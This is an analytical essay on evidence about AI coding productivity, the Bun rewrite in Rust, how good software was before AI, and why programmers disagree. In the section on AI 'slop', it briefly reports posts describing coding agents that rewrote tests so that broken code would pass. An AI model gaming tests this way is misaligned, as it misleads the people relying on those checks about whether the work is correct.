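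The METR survey suggests that even the answers about value are too high. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the trial in which developers had overestimated how much AI helped them. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more of the questions. METR could examine published work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. The sample was also far from random, since outside METR's staff and their contacts, only about 2% of the people it emailed replied.

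In the same survey, respondents guessed that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's trial was measuring a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so both results could be right, but the mismatch is still a reason to doubt the respondents' answers about 2026.

In February 2026, METR (2026) also estimated time savings from the January records of seven technical staff members' conversations with coding agents. It estimated that agents had made them between 1.5 and 13 times as fast on the tasks they used them for. The researcher who made the estimate called it a soft upper bound and thought the true gain in productivity was much lower, because people give agents the tasks that agents are good at.

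In 2025, Atlassian, which sells software for planning and tracking teams' work, surveyed 3,500 developers and managers in six countries, and 68% of the developers said AI saved them more than ten hours a week. In its survey a year later, the share was 26%, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell From 68% to 26%* (2026). The tools improved greatly during that year, so the drop can't mean that they became less useful.

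Inside IT's *Zeitersparnis durch KI in der Softwareentwicklung sinkt* (2026), a Swiss news report, gives the new share as 25%. It also reports that 87% of the developers agreed that AI helped them write and ship code faster, but 65% said they had extra work reviewing its code. About half said that searching for information and attending meetings slowed them down. This fits the arithmetic of the last section, where faster coding shifts work to other stages. Inside IT says that 72% found more friction in their work than before AI. But InfoQ reports that 28% noticed less friction. The two figures add up to 100%, so the 72% probably includes people who noticed no change.

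The fall has other possible explanations. Atlassian surveyed fewer than half as many people in 2026, and they may have been a different mix. Developers may also have become more realistic. The 68% was probably too high to begin with, since it comes from the same year as METR's first trial, in which developers thought they were saving time but were losing it. And someone who has used an agent every day for a year may no longer remember how long things took by hand. We can't separate these explanations using the survey, and Atlassian has a reason to emphasize friction between colleagues, because its products are meant to reduce it.

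### A program rewritten in Rust

The biggest claims about speed come from very large jobs, which trials with two-hour tasks can't test. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, outside a browser. Jarred Sumner wrote its first version alone in a year. In May 2026 he had Claude translate all 535,000 lines from the programming language Zig into another, Rust, in 11 days, supervising the work by himself. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Bun, 2026), he discloses that he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and that he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the job.

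Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, points out that the AI usage would have cost $165,000 at Anthropic's prices, or $15,000 a day. Few open-source projects could pay that, and Lockwood doubts that it includes the computers that repeatedly ran Bun's tests. Lockwood also found that by July 27, eleven weeks after Bun's last stable release, the Rust version had not had a stable release. The number of unresolved pull requests from Bun's own bot had risen from 1,277 on July 9 to 2,475.

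The release of Bun's Rust rewrite kept slipping. *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, by Tero Piirainen, a developer who uses Bun, lists promised release dates from July 7 to August 18. By then the project had more than 5,000 open pull requests. The translation took 11 days, but more than three months later it was still not ready for a stable release. Part of the delay was probably extra work, since the Bun team said the new version also fixed over 3,000 issues.

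The Rust version of Bun was already in wide use, though. Sumner wrote that Claude Code had run on it since June 17 and that hardly anyone had noticed. In *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now* (2026), Willison describes finding the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of Claude Code.

AI is unusually well suited to rewriting existing programs. The old program already settles most of what Brooks called the essential difficulty, deciding what the program should do in every case. It also gives an agent a way to check the new program, by running both on the same input and comparing the results. The agent can do this thousands of times without asking anybody, and correct its own mistakes as it goes. The developers in METR's study had no such check, because whether their changes were right depended partly on what other people on the project would accept, and much of that was unwritten. The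 rebuild of Next.js, which left out some of the old tests, shows the problem with an incomplete check.

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, is scathing about the Bun project in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026). According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), one of his arguments is that if Bun's tests are good enough to justify trusting a million lines of Rust that no person has reviewed, they should have caught the bugs in the Zig version. This is a good point, but it doesn't account for Rust's own checks. Many of the old bugs were memory mistakes, such as using a piece of memory after giving it up. Tests easily miss these because they may cause trouble only occasionally, but Rust's compiler, the program that turns the code into something a computer can run, refuses most code that contains them. Kelley is right about other kinds of mistake, because tests that couldn't find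 them in the old program won't find them in the new one. Claude Code's customers also check Bun by using it, though probably only the parts that Claude Code needs.

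## How good software was before AI coding tools

The argument over Bun's rewrite was partly about how buggy the old version had been. People have similar arguments about software in general, and if Bjarnason is right, their view of its quality shapes what they expect from AI. The evidence on how good software was before AI coding tools spread is limited. Several organizations measured something related to it, but each measured a different thing, and some of them sell remedies for the problem they were measuring.

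### What quality means

Software quality is how well a program meets people's needs, now and as those needs change. External quality, the part that users experience, includes whether the program gives correct answers, keeps running, responds quickly, protects people's data and works for someone who can't see the screen. Users notice some of this at once, but a security hole can stay hidden for years. Internal quality is how easy the code is to understand and change, and only the people who work on the code see it.

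A payroll program can pay 300 people correctly every month for ten years even though its programmer copied the tax rules into forty places and wrote no tests. Such a program has excellent external quality but terrible internal quality. Nobody outside the office notices the problem until the government changes the tax rates. Then someone has to find all forty copies, and if they miss one, some staff get the wrong pay. A booking site can have the opposite problem, with neatly organized, fully tested code but gray text so pale that many older people can't read it.

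The blog post *Does code quality still matter?* (2026) argues that internal quality matters as long as people have to review the code, work with it and fix its bugs. It leaves open what will happen if people stop. Almost all the figures on software before AI concern external quality or the projects that produced the software, rather than the code itself.

### The case that software was already bad

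Bjarnason made this case bluntly in 2023, in a talk at a hackerspace in Reykjavík, *Generative AI and software development*, and in an essay that grew out of it, *Modern software quality*. One of the slides for the talk describes the industry as "really bad at software development". The essay begins with a chain of stores in Iceland that put new software on its tills. The scanners charged people the wrong amounts, and the tills kept freezing. When staff explained the delays, customers who ran businesses themselves tended to reply that their own upgrades had gone the same way. This is a single anonymous story, and people remember bad upgrades better than smooth ones, so Bjarnason also relies on statistics.

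The Standish Group, a consulting firm, has published surveys of software projects since 1994. Its *CHAOS Report 2015* covers more than 25,000 projects from 2011 to 2015. Standish counted a project as successful if it finished in roughly the estimated time, stayed within budget and satisfied the customer. It sorted the rest into "challenged" and "failed".

| Project size | Successful | Challenged | Failed |
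|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 61% | 32% | 7% |
| Moderate | 24% | 64% | 12% |
| Medium | 12% | 62% | 26% |
| Large | 11% | 59% | 30% |
| Grand | 6% | 51% | 43% |

In an earlier essay, *Software Crisis 2.0*, Bjarnason concluded that the industry is good at small projects and bad at everything else. He conceded that the companies Standish surveys probably don't represent the whole industry, but added, without giving evidence, that the rest is almost certainly much worse.

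A bigger problem is that Standish compares projects with their own forecasts. Suppose two identical projects each cost $1 million, but one manager had forecast $800,000 and the other, who was more experienced, had forecast $1.5 million. Only the second project can count as a success, although the software is the same. In *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures*, Eveleens and Verhoef (2010) applied Standish's definitions to 5,457 forecasts from 1,211 real projects and found that the results bore no relation to what had happened. They concluded that Standish's figures were meaningless because they averaged forecasts with unknown biases, and that managers who aim for success by these definitions will learn to forecast badly.

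Others had already questioned Standish's figures. In 1994 Standish reported that projects overran their budgets by 189% on average, and researchers, consultants and government advisers repeated the number for years. Jorgensen and Molokken-Ostvold (2006), in *How large are software cost overruns?*, compared it with other surveys and concluded that it was probably much too high. Dominguez complained on the website Project Smart that Standish's measure of success left out quality, risk and customer satisfaction. Standish partly addressed this in 2015 by replacing its test of whether a project delivered the planned features with a test of whether the customer was satisfied. This lowered that year's success rate from 36% to 29%. But Standish kept the tests of time and budget, so Eveleens and Verhoef's objection still applies.

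The time and budget tests account for much of the low success rate. In the 2015 data, only 40% of projects finished on time and 44% within budget. Standish also asked whether projects were satisfactory, valuable and in line with their goals, and between 56% and 62% passed each of these tests. So a "challenged" project may have produced good software late.

The pattern by size is more believable than the overall rate. Large projects are harder to forecast, which explains some of the pattern, but 43% of them also returned very low value, compared with 11% of small ones. The failure rate was the same under the old and new definitions of success, which suggests that most projects counted as failures collapsed rather than merely disappointed. Standish has an interest in this finding, though, because it sells a service that breaks large projects into small ones.

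*The Cost of Poor Software Quality in the US* (2022) estimates that poor software cost the country at least $2.41 trillion in 2022, about a tenth of the American economy. It was published by CISQ, an industry consortium that develops standards for measuring code. Most of the figure comes from the 2020 edition, which combined 88 online sources with expert judgment to arrive at $2.08 trillion. For 2022, CISQ raised the largest item, losses from failures of systems in use, from $1.56 trillion to about $1.8 trillion to allow for inflation, and assumed that the other items had not grown.

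Some of the numbers behind the estimate are hard to believe. CISQ cites a count of 606 software failures in 2017 that supposedly cost $1.7 trillion, or $2.8 billion each on average. But CISQ also lists the SolarWinds hack, in which attackers hid malicious code in a widely used network management program, among the biggest failures of 2021 and 2022. By CISQ's figures, the hack cost about 100 companies an average of $12 million each and SolarWinds itself $90 million. That totals about $1.3 billion, less than half the 2017 average.

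CISQ also suggests that cybercrime makes up about 80% of the losses from failures, based on the assumption that the United States bears 24% of the worldwide cost of cybercrime. Many of these crimes begin with a stolen password or a convincing email, and better code would not always have prevented them. CISQ's categories include $607 billion for finding and fixing defects, although even good developers would have to do some of that work. The sponsors of the 2022 edition, Synopsys and Undo, sell tools for finding defects.

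As one indication of internal quality, CISQ reports that the average developer spends 13.5 hours of a 41.1-hour week dealing with technical debt. That is about a third of the week, though the figure depends on which hours people count as debt rather than ordinary maintenance.

**Accessible websites.** Surveys of websites provide much stronger evidence. In February 2019, WebAIM (2019), an organization that works on web accessibility, ran an automated checker on the home pages of a million leading websites to look for violations of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, a set of international rules for making pages usable by disabled people. It found at least one violation on 97.8% of the pages, and an average of 59.6 errors per page. On 85% of pages, some text had too little contrast with its background. On 68%, at least one image lacked the written description that software reads aloud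 to blind visitors. The most popular sites did no better than the rest.

A program counts the errors, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's memory or forecast, but the program misses many of them. WebAIM thinks that automated tools can detect only about 25% of possible violations, and HTTP Archive (2025) cites a comparison in which every popular tool caught fewer than half of the errors. But a single faint caption is enough for a page to fail, so the 97.8% includes pages that most disabled people could use without trouble. The survey also covers only one aspect of quality, which many developers never think about, and a site that fails may still be fast, secure and correct.

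The web was not getting steadily worse either. *This still not for everyone* (Ott, 2026) gives yearly figures showing that the share of failing pages fell slightly to 96.8% by 2022. It was 94.8% in 2025, when some of the pages probably contained AI-written code. Between 2019 and 2025, the number of elements on the average page, such as buttons, images and blocks of text, grew by 61%, but the average number of errors fell to 51 (WebAIM, 2025). The share of elements with an error fell from 7.6% to 4.1%.

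**Security flaws.** Pessimists can also point to the number of known vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. The CVE Program, sponsored by the US government, gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability an identifier. It published 6,457 records in 2016 and 25,059 in 2022, according to its *25th Anniversary Report* (2024). But the number of organizations that could publish records rose from 24 to 263 over the same period. In late 2016 the program began requiring these organizations, many of them software makers, to publish records for their own products, and the yearly total more than doubled in 2017. Software can't have become twice as bad in one year, so at least part of that increase must come from the change in reporting.

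Counts from the AI era are even harder to interpret. The monthly total of vulnerabilities rose from 4,275 in January 2026 to 17,223 in November, according to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026). Gamblin's *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026) attributed the rise in the first four months to two organizations that had greatly expanded their cataloging, partly by adding old flaws that had never had an identifier. That expansion can't explain all of the later rise, because Gamblin forecast only 5,593 for November. AI tools that search for flaws probably account for much of the difference. Éireann Leverett of FIRST, an association of security teams, told SecurityBrief that people had become much better at finding flaws in software, and that software had not suddenly become less secure.

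If so, the AI tools also provide evidence about the software that people wrote before them. Gamblin reports that Anthropic's models found 22 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in one version of its Firefox browser, and that a newer model found 271 long-standing bugs fixed two versions later. Firefox's code has been public for more than two decades, and security researchers have searched it for flaws throughout that time. Less closely examined programs probably contain more bugs for their size.

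### The case that it was good enough

The computer scientist Bertrand Meyer often criticizes how people write software, but he rejects talk of a crisis. In *Apocalypse no! (Part 2)* (2013), he argues that the field has made tremendous progress over five decades, and that neither its remaining problems nor anyone's wish to sell a product justifies disparaging it. His point about selling is relevant to some of the evidence above, since Standish sells advice and CISQ's sponsors sell tools.

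Industry-wide averages also hide large differences between fields. Aviation regulators require the makers of flight software to show how they checked it, and they require more evidence where a fault could do more harm. No regulator requires this for a marketing website, where a fault may lose the owner a few visitors. Strict checking doesn't guarantee safety, though. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed their noses down. The main mistake was in what the software was designed to do, which careful coding can't correct.

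A single grade for the whole software industry makes little sense, because even the ranking of fields depends on what people measure. In WebAIM's 2025 survey, government home pages had the fewest accessibility errors of any category, with an average of 37, and shopping sites had the most, with 71. In the Standish data, government projects had the lowest success rate of any named industry, at 21%, and retail projects had the highest, at 35%. The two surveys cover different years and organizations, but they suggest that a field can be good at delivering projects and bad at serving disabled users, or the reverse.

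Defenders of the industry can also point out that people keep choosing its products. If users cared a great deal about reliability, a more reliable rival should win them over. This argument is reasonable for a phone app that people choose for themselves and can easily delete. It's weaker for the office software Bjarnason has in mind, because the buyer often isn't the user and switching products is expensive. Buyers also can't see most security flaws. And if every available product is unreliable, their choices don't show whether they would have paid more for a reliable one.

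It can even make sense to release software with known bugs. Suppose a bug will probably cause one hour of downtime over a program's life and would cost $300,000 to fix. According to CISQ, an hour of downtime costs a media company $90,000 on average and a large brokerage $6.48 million. The media company should therefore leave the bug alone, but the brokerage should fix it. That would be true even if CISQ's averages were off by a factor of three. Repairs can also introduce new bugs, which is another reason to leave a harmless one alone.

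By Gamblin's figures, fewer than 1% of the vulnerability records he expected from the two fast-growing organizations would need prompt action. He counted a vulnerability as urgent if attackers had already exploited it or if a standard scoring system gave more than a 10% chance that they would. He was advising companies on which flaws in other people's software to deal with first, but the same logic applies to the companies that make the software.

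The calculation leaves out bugs the company doesn't know about, and the Firefox findings suggest there are many of them. It also counts only the company's own losses, so the $90,000 does not include whatever the media company's readers lost during that hour.

### Three meanings of "poor"

People who call software poor may be making any of three claims, and the evidence supports them to different degrees.

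People who say software was already bad may mean that it is worse than it could be. This is almost certainly true. In 2025, 96% of the accessibility errors WebAIM detected were of six types, such as faint text and missing image descriptions, all of which developers already know how to fix. Firefox's developers fixed hundreds of bugs once they knew about them. But the claim is a weak one, because nearly everything people make could be better if someone spent more on it.

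People who say software is bad may mean that it is worse than users would pay for. To show this, someone would have to find improvements that are worth more to buyers than they cost to make. The evidence is mixed. Standish's figures on value suggest that many companies that commissioned large systems got a bad deal. The popularity of consumer apps suggests that their users are fairly content, or at least don't mind the faults enough to leave. CISQ's total doesn't help here because CISQ doesn't estimate what it would have cost to prevent the losses. A company that loses $1 million a year to faults hasn't made a mistake if preventing them would have cost $2 million a year.

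Or they may mean that software is worse than society should accept. This is partly a moral judgment, and it depends on who gets hurt. An online shop may lose little money by turning away blind customers, and its other customers may be happy. WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* (2026), written after the average number of errors per page had risen to 56.1, asks why people still accept this and argues that many organizations find the effect on disabled people easy to overlook. The same issue arises when criminals use flaws in one company's software to steal another's data, or when a faulty update grounds flights, as one from the security company CrowdStrike did in July 2024.

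The accessibility surveys are much better evidence for this third claim than the Standish figures. An office system that arrives late and over budget is mostly a problem for the company that ordered it, or for taxpayers if the buyer is a government.

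## Why poor existing software supports opposite conclusions

People who accept the harshest reading of this evidence, that software was much worse than society should tolerate, could still disagree about AI. Some would fear that it will produce more bad software, some would say it can hardly do worse, and others would hope it makes good software affordable. Bjarnason's explanation of the disagreement covers those who fear more bad software and those who thought software was fine all along, but it leaves out anyone who thinks software was bad and AI might help.

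### Bjarnason's two worlds

Bjarnason published *The two worlds of programming* on March 16, 2026 (the version dated April 16 is a repost). The essay opens in a Bristol bar in late 2000, after the dot-com crash, where some drunken founders offered a table of media students jobs and stock options in their new company. Bjarnason, a student himself, was the only one who doubted them, and nobody ever heard from the founders again. He thinks the others trusted the founders because the students who could go out on a weeknight had no job or family and knew the web only as something new and full of promise. The students whose dot-com employers had collapsed were at home.

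He thinks programmers divide in much the same way over AI. Some believe the software industry has become more and more successful. Others believe it has been in a worsening crisis since at least 2007, when, on his account, the United States responded to the financial crash by letting finance take over every other industry. Software companies could then make more money from subsidized prices, monopolies and customers who couldn't leave than from doing the job well, so quality stopped mattering and they had little reason to correct the bad habits that set in.

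His evidence that poor quality goes unpunished is CrowdStrike, whose faulty update crashed computers around the world in 2024. When he wrote the essay, its shares were worth more than at their peak before the outage. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a share price reflects everything investors expect a company to earn, and CrowdStrike's might have been higher still without the outage. Customers may also have decided that an outage like this was a smaller risk than going without protection from hackers. But the outage clearly didn't ruin the company, and a company that can survive a penalty that easily may not spend much to avoid the next one.

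Bjarnason writes that both camps see LLMs as a way to scale up existing practices with "minimal human observation". One camp thinks this will make the world ten times richer, and the other expects a catastrophe.

He is probably right that people pay less attention. Of the 116 people who answered the survey in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. All but one had accepted AI code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Yet 87% preferred working alongside an AI to full automation, so many seem to want to supervise the AI more than they do. These figures have no baseline for comparison, and programmers don't read every line of their colleagues' code either.

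It is less clear whether AI merely scales up existing practices, though it may do so for individuals. Orosz and Nilsson's *The impact of AI on software engineers in 2026* (2026) concluded from more than 900 survey responses by readers of their newsletter that AI amplifies tendencies engineers already had. But AI models also found hundreds of bugs in Firefox that Mozilla's existing practices had missed, so an industry can keep its bad habits and still acquire tools that do something new.

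The conclusion people draw from poor software therefore also depends on what they assume AI does to it. Three of the four arguments in the table start from poor software, and each has a different conclusion.

| Starting point | Further premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Software is poor | AI makes much more of it, no better than before | Harm spreads |
| Software is poor | AI code replaces human code and is about as bad | Little is lost |
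| Software is good | AI keeps whatever made it good | More software is good |
| Software is poor because care is expensive | AI makes care cheap, and people will use more of it | Software improves |

### Poor software, multiplied

The pessimists' argument holds only if AI writes code at least as badly as people did. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) analyzed 1,154 Reddit and Hacker News posts about low-quality AI output. One programmer wrote that "almost all code ever written is mediocre (or worse)" and that LLMs had learned to copy it without understanding it.

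A model that learned from mediocre code doesn't have to write mediocre code, though, because it also learned from good code and from what programmers have written about telling the two apart. AI companies then train it further by rewarding code that passes tests. This favors code that works, though not necessarily code that is easy to change, and it can also lead models to tamper with the tests. Some of the posts, all from 2025 or earlier, describe agents that rewrote tests so that broken code would pass.

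The argument also holds only if harm grows with the amount of software. Most of the extra apps that Demirer and colleagues counted had hardly any users, so using them can't have harmed many people. But some harm comes before a program has any users. Baltes and colleagues cite curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose maintainers stopped paying rewards for bug reports because AI-generated reports took up their time without identifying real faults. One commenter's team received 30 pull requests a day and had six people to review them.

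The hardest step to justify is from "poor" to "harmful on balance". A food bank that tracks its stock on paper may be better off with an ugly app that crashes once a week. Most people who call today's software terrible wouldn't want to switch it all off, so they must think that most of it is better than nothing. To expect a catastrophe, they have to believe that the next wave of software will be worse than nothing, and the poor quality of existing software doesn't show that. Bjarnason's point about incentives offers some support for that belief, because companies that can profit from software whose failures hurt other people may release programs that do more harm than good.

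### Poor software, easily matched

People who defend AI code often reply that human programmers also write plenty of buggy and insecure code. *Coding with LLMs can lead to more and better software* (2023), a blog post, makes this argument and proposes comparing AI with human programmers. It reports that code from an LLM typically had far fewer bugs than the same code from a recent graduate of a bootcamp, a short intensive programming course.

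This is a fair reply to anyone who compares AI with a perfect programmer. But it supports the conclusion that little is lost only if AI code replaces human code rather than adding to it. Daniotti and colleagues' figures suggest that it mostly did at first. That assumption looks less plausible now that people who use every kind of AI tool save nearly three times as many changes as before.

It also matters whether equally buggy code does equal harm. The 2023 blog post notes that an LLM's bugs are "characteristically different" from a person's. Programmers make different mistakes, but one model can give millions of people the same mistake, and an attacker who learns of it can look for it everywhere. When human code fails, someone can often remember what it was meant to do. But in the *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* survey, 93% of respondents said AI had solved a problem for them in a way they didn't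 understand. A commenter in Baltes and colleagues' study said they could find pieces that showed deep understanding even in a colleague's bad code, but found nothing in AI slop.

Some software has to meet a high standard even if the average is low. Code no better than the average marketing website's would be dangerous in a pacemaker. People may also think the existing average is unacceptable. Someone who objects to home pages having an average of 51 accessibility errors won't be reassured to hear that AI makes just as many.

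### Good software, and more of it

The optimists in Bjarnason's essay reason that software has done a lot of good, so more of it will do more good. This assumes that new programs will be as valuable, on average, as existing ones. But people have mostly made the programs they thought were worth making at the old price, so the next ones will on average be worth less.

Unimpressive programs can still be worth making. Suppose a program would be worth $30,000 to a company but would cost $50,000 to write and maintain by hand, so the company does without it. If agents reduce the whole cost, including checking and maintenance, to $10,000, the company makes the program and gains $20,000. Many such programs can add up to a large gain even if none of them is impressive. This calculation is wrong only if the company has misjudged the cost or if other people bear part of it.

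The optimists' argument also assumes that AI will preserve whatever made software good. If software was good because experienced people read each other's code and argued about it, then a way of working that needs less of their attention may make it worse. Someone who admires the industry could therefore be pessimistic about AI, and would fit neither of Bjarnason's two camps. Beck, who expects most AI-written code to be terrible and some of it to be revolutionary, doesn't fit either camp.

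### Poor software, because care is expensive

*Coding with LLMs can lead to more and better software* also argues, more hopefully, that programmers can spend the time they save on reviewing code, testing it and thinking about what it should do. LLMs can help with the review and write the tedious tests. Because prototypes become quick to build, a team can try several designs and keep the best. The post retells a well-known story, which exists in several versions, about a teacher who graded half a class on the quality of their work and the other half on quantity, and found that the best work came from the half graded on quantity. The story is a poor analogy for using AI, because the students improved by making each piece themselves, and someone who asks an agent for fifty programs gets much less practice.

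A media company sensibly ignored a bug because fixing it would cost $300,000 and the bug would probably cost only $90,000. If AI cuts the cost of the repair from $300,000 to $30,000, the company should fix the bug. Many known faults probably remain for the same reason, and cheaper repairs should lead companies to fix some of them.

Other faults survive although they were always cheap to fix. Darkening faint text takes a few minutes, yet most leading home pages had text that was too faint in 2019. The cause looks more like ignorance or indifference than cost, and making software cheaper won't help much if nobody wanted the improvement. AI tools could still help by choosing readable colors without being asked. WebAIM's surveys show no sign of this so far, since the average number of errors rose between 2025 and 2026, but agents had only just become dependable by then.

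People must also use the saved time to take more care. An engineer wrote to the computer scientist and author Cal Newport that, when reviewing an agent's code, it was "easy to just blow it off", especially when everyone was trying to work ten times as fast. Many commenters in Baltes and colleagues' sample blamed incentives that reward quantity, such as GitHub's charts of how much code each person contributes. So AI should lead to better software where a failure costs the maker a lot of money, and mostly to more software where it costs the maker little.

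### Do old opinions of the industry predict opinions of AI?

Bjarnason claims that the loudest critics of AI coding were already warning about the industry's dysfunction, and that most of its loudest supporters were already enthusiastic about software. A researcher could test this by comparing what a large group of programmers thought of the industry before AI coding tools spread with what the same people think of those tools now. Nobody seems to have done this, and Bjarnason offers no data.

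The closest research is about personality. In *How Developer Personality Shapes the Use of AI Coding Assistants*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed research on how people's personalities relate to their opinions of LLM tools. None of the twelve studies they found was about software developers, so they surveyed 29 developers at three companies in early 2025 and got 11 responses to a second survey a year later. In both surveys, more extraverted developers reported better experiences with AI in their private programming. More agreeable developers reported worse experiences at work in 2025 and better ones in 2026, but with so few people, this reversal could easily be chance. Personality was more closely related to developers' experiences with the tools than to their expectations. This is weak evidence that opinions form through use, especially since the developers reported their expectations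 afterward, from memory.

Much bigger surveys show that opinions change. Stack Overflow's yearly survey, which had more than 49,000 respondents in 2025, found that 77% of developers viewed AI tools favorably in 2023, 72% in 2024 and 60% in 2025, according to Tech.co's *Survey*. The share who trusted the tools' accuracy fell from 43% to 33% between 2024 and 2025, even though more developers were using them, as Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports. Software written before AI didn't get worse during those two years, so something else must have changed the answers. Developers may have been disappointed by the tools, or the survey may have reached different people each year.

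CIO Dive reports that experienced developers were the most skeptical in the 2025 survey. This fits Bjarnason's story about the bar, since people who have worked in an industry longer have seen more of its failures. But experienced developers are also more likely to work on large, old programs that they know well, and METR's first trial found that AI slowed people down on such programs.

The critics in Baltes and colleagues' study tend to blame the industry. The researchers tagged 256 posts as about incentives, cost-cutting and other structural causes, and 227 as about the limits of the tools. One commenter compared AI to moving work offshore, which makes the task itself cheaper but adds the work of supervising it and fixing mistakes. That is close to Bjarnason's view that AI extends old habits. The researchers searched for the exact phrase "AI slop", so they mostly found people who already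 disliked the results, and the study can't show whether enthusiasts had a higher opinion of the industry.

Bjarnason's own record supports him only in part. In May 2023, he wrote that the best he could expect from LLMs was a "massive acceleration of Silicon Valley's worst instincts" (Bjarnason, 2023), so he held his present view long before agents were any good. In *Have I hardened against LLMs?*, a February 2026 reply to a reader, Bjarnason (2026) wrote that his opinion of the technology was about the same, but his opinion of the industry had changed dramatically because he had described the harms of AI and his peers had carried on regardless. He had never expected much of them, but his view of AI had lowered his view of the industry further. A survey of programmers' current opinions of AI and the industry might therefore find a strong link without showing which opinion came first.

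He also dislikes LLMs for reasons that don't depend on the quality of existing software, including deceptive design, child abuse images in their training data and damage to education.

### Other explanations

Les Orchard, a web developer for more than three decades, thinks the split is between people who love writing code and people who love what it does. In *Grief and the AI Split* (2026) he writes that the two kinds of programmer used to look the same because both had to write code by hand, until AI forced them to choose whether to keep doing so. Orchard learned to program at seven, on a Commodore 64, because he wanted to make things happen on the screen, and he still enjoys that when an agent writes the code. He grieves for the open web and for a career that has become less certain, while others mourn the craft itself.

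Lambda Land describes a similar divide between caring about the product and caring about what programming does for programmers. It proposes that companies adopt a "gym day" on which developers write and debug code by hand.

This explains people's feelings about AI better than their predictions. For example, someone can mourn the craft of writing code by hand because the tools work. Orchard quotes Nolan Lawson, who wrote about missing the feel of handmade code and added that he neither celebrates the new world nor resists it. Orchard's evidence is his own experience and a few essays by other programmers.

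There is more evidence for differences in tools and ways of working. Fowler (2025), in *Some thoughts on LLMs and Software Development*, complained that surveys of AI's effects ignored how people used it. As far as he could tell, most people used autocomplete, while those he knew who got the most value let an LLM read and edit their files directly. Demirer and colleagues later found that supervised agents raised commits about three times as much as autocomplete did. Two programmers can therefore disagree about "AI coding" even if both describe their experience accurately. The project also matters, because working on a new program is very different for an agent from working on a tangled old one.

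People also have different things at stake. A hobbyist whose timer app crashes can restart it, while an engineer who crashes a company's product may lose their job. Some people send AI-written code, while others have to review it. Baltes and colleagues call this a tragedy of the commons, in which each person gains from using a shared resource, here reviewers' time and trust, and everyone loses when it wears out. Bjarnason (2026), in *The old world of tech is dying*, compares LLMs to leaded gasoline, which may benefit an individual user but does terrible damage when everyone uses it. If that is right, happy users and alarmed maintainers could both be reporting their experience correctly.

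Money gives both sides a reason to exaggerate. Amodei and Altman sell coding tools, while Bjarnason sells books about the software crisis and the business risks of generative AI. Some programmers fear for their income, and one commenter quoted by Baltes and colleagues looked forward to charging a good price for cleaning up the mess. Within companies, executives and engineers often expect different things. A retreat held by the consultancy Thoughtworks found that this gap is a bigger risk than any technical limitation, according to Fowler's *Fragments* (2026). Interests like these help explain who speaks loudest, but the people who have them may still be right.

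### Can either side persuade the other?

One reader of Bjarnason's essay complained on the forum that a long anecdote obscured its thesis, and that Bjarnason had not investigated the different ways people code, from leaving everything to an agent to using no LLM. The second complaint is fair, because ways of working are a serious alternative to his explanation and he doesn't consider them. Another critic had an LLM rewrite the essay. The new version describes a different divide, between people who see programming as producing code and people who see it as understanding complex systems, and it omits the state of the industry.

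Bjarnason says that neither group can say anything that will change the other's mind, because they differ in worldview. Experience can change people's minds, though. In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, Newport describes a senior engineer in Silicon Valley who was skeptical of AI until he tried Claude Code. In January he guessed that it had cut a week-long task to two days. Later, features he had built with it crashed his company's product twice, and his boss threatened to fire him if it happened again. He went back to writing most of his code by hand, and now uses LLMs for tests and throwaway scripts.

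Some people change their minds for other reasons. One engineer who commented on Newport's article used Claude Fable to fix a difficult bug and spent days checking the result, which passed a strict review. The following week the engineer could barely explain the fix to a manager, and decided to return to coding by hand. Another commenter, who mostly works on new projects, reports having no such trouble and a lot of fun. Both chose to comment on a critical article, so their experiences are little evidence about programmers in general. People also change their minds in the other direction. Most of the developers interviewed for GitHub's *The new identity of a developer* said their feelings about the future of the work changed only after direct experience, but GitHub sells AI coding tools and so has an interest in this finding.

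None of these people changed their minds because of an argument, so Bjarnason could be right about what the two groups can say to each other. But much of their disagreement is factual. Without agreeing about the industry's past, they could agree in advance on what would count as evidence that AI code fails more often, or that teams use the time they save to test.

Facts won't settle how much software failure is acceptable. In *"AI discourse" is a joke*, purplesyringa argues that this was always the real dispute, and that programmers were having it long before LLMs. Some will accept lower quality to reach the market first, while others think it wrong to make users put up with the results. The post links these attitudes to political views without offering evidence, and opens by warning readers to take it with a grain of salt. It is more persuasive in explaining why technical arguments fail,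 since a list of bugs in AI code won't sway someone who already knew about them and thought the tradeoff worthwhile. purplesyringa still thinks people can be persuaded by appeals to fairness and consideration for others.

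## Who pays when software fails

When people tolerate unreliable software, others often bear the harm. A company that tests a program less keeps all the money it saves. If the program fails, the company may lose some business, but its customers lose data and working time, and people who never chose the program may miss a flight or have their records stolen. How AI affects users therefore depends partly on whether software companies have a reason to put any of the money AI saves them into reliability.

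### Harm that falls on other people

Software makers have less reason to prevent costs that fall on other people. *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, describes how countries handled disputes in which bank customers denied making a cash machine withdrawal. In the United States, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud while spending less on security, because they spent the money more effectively. The countries differed in other ways too, but it is hard to explain why the banks that spent more had more fraud unless many of them were spending the money on the wrong things.

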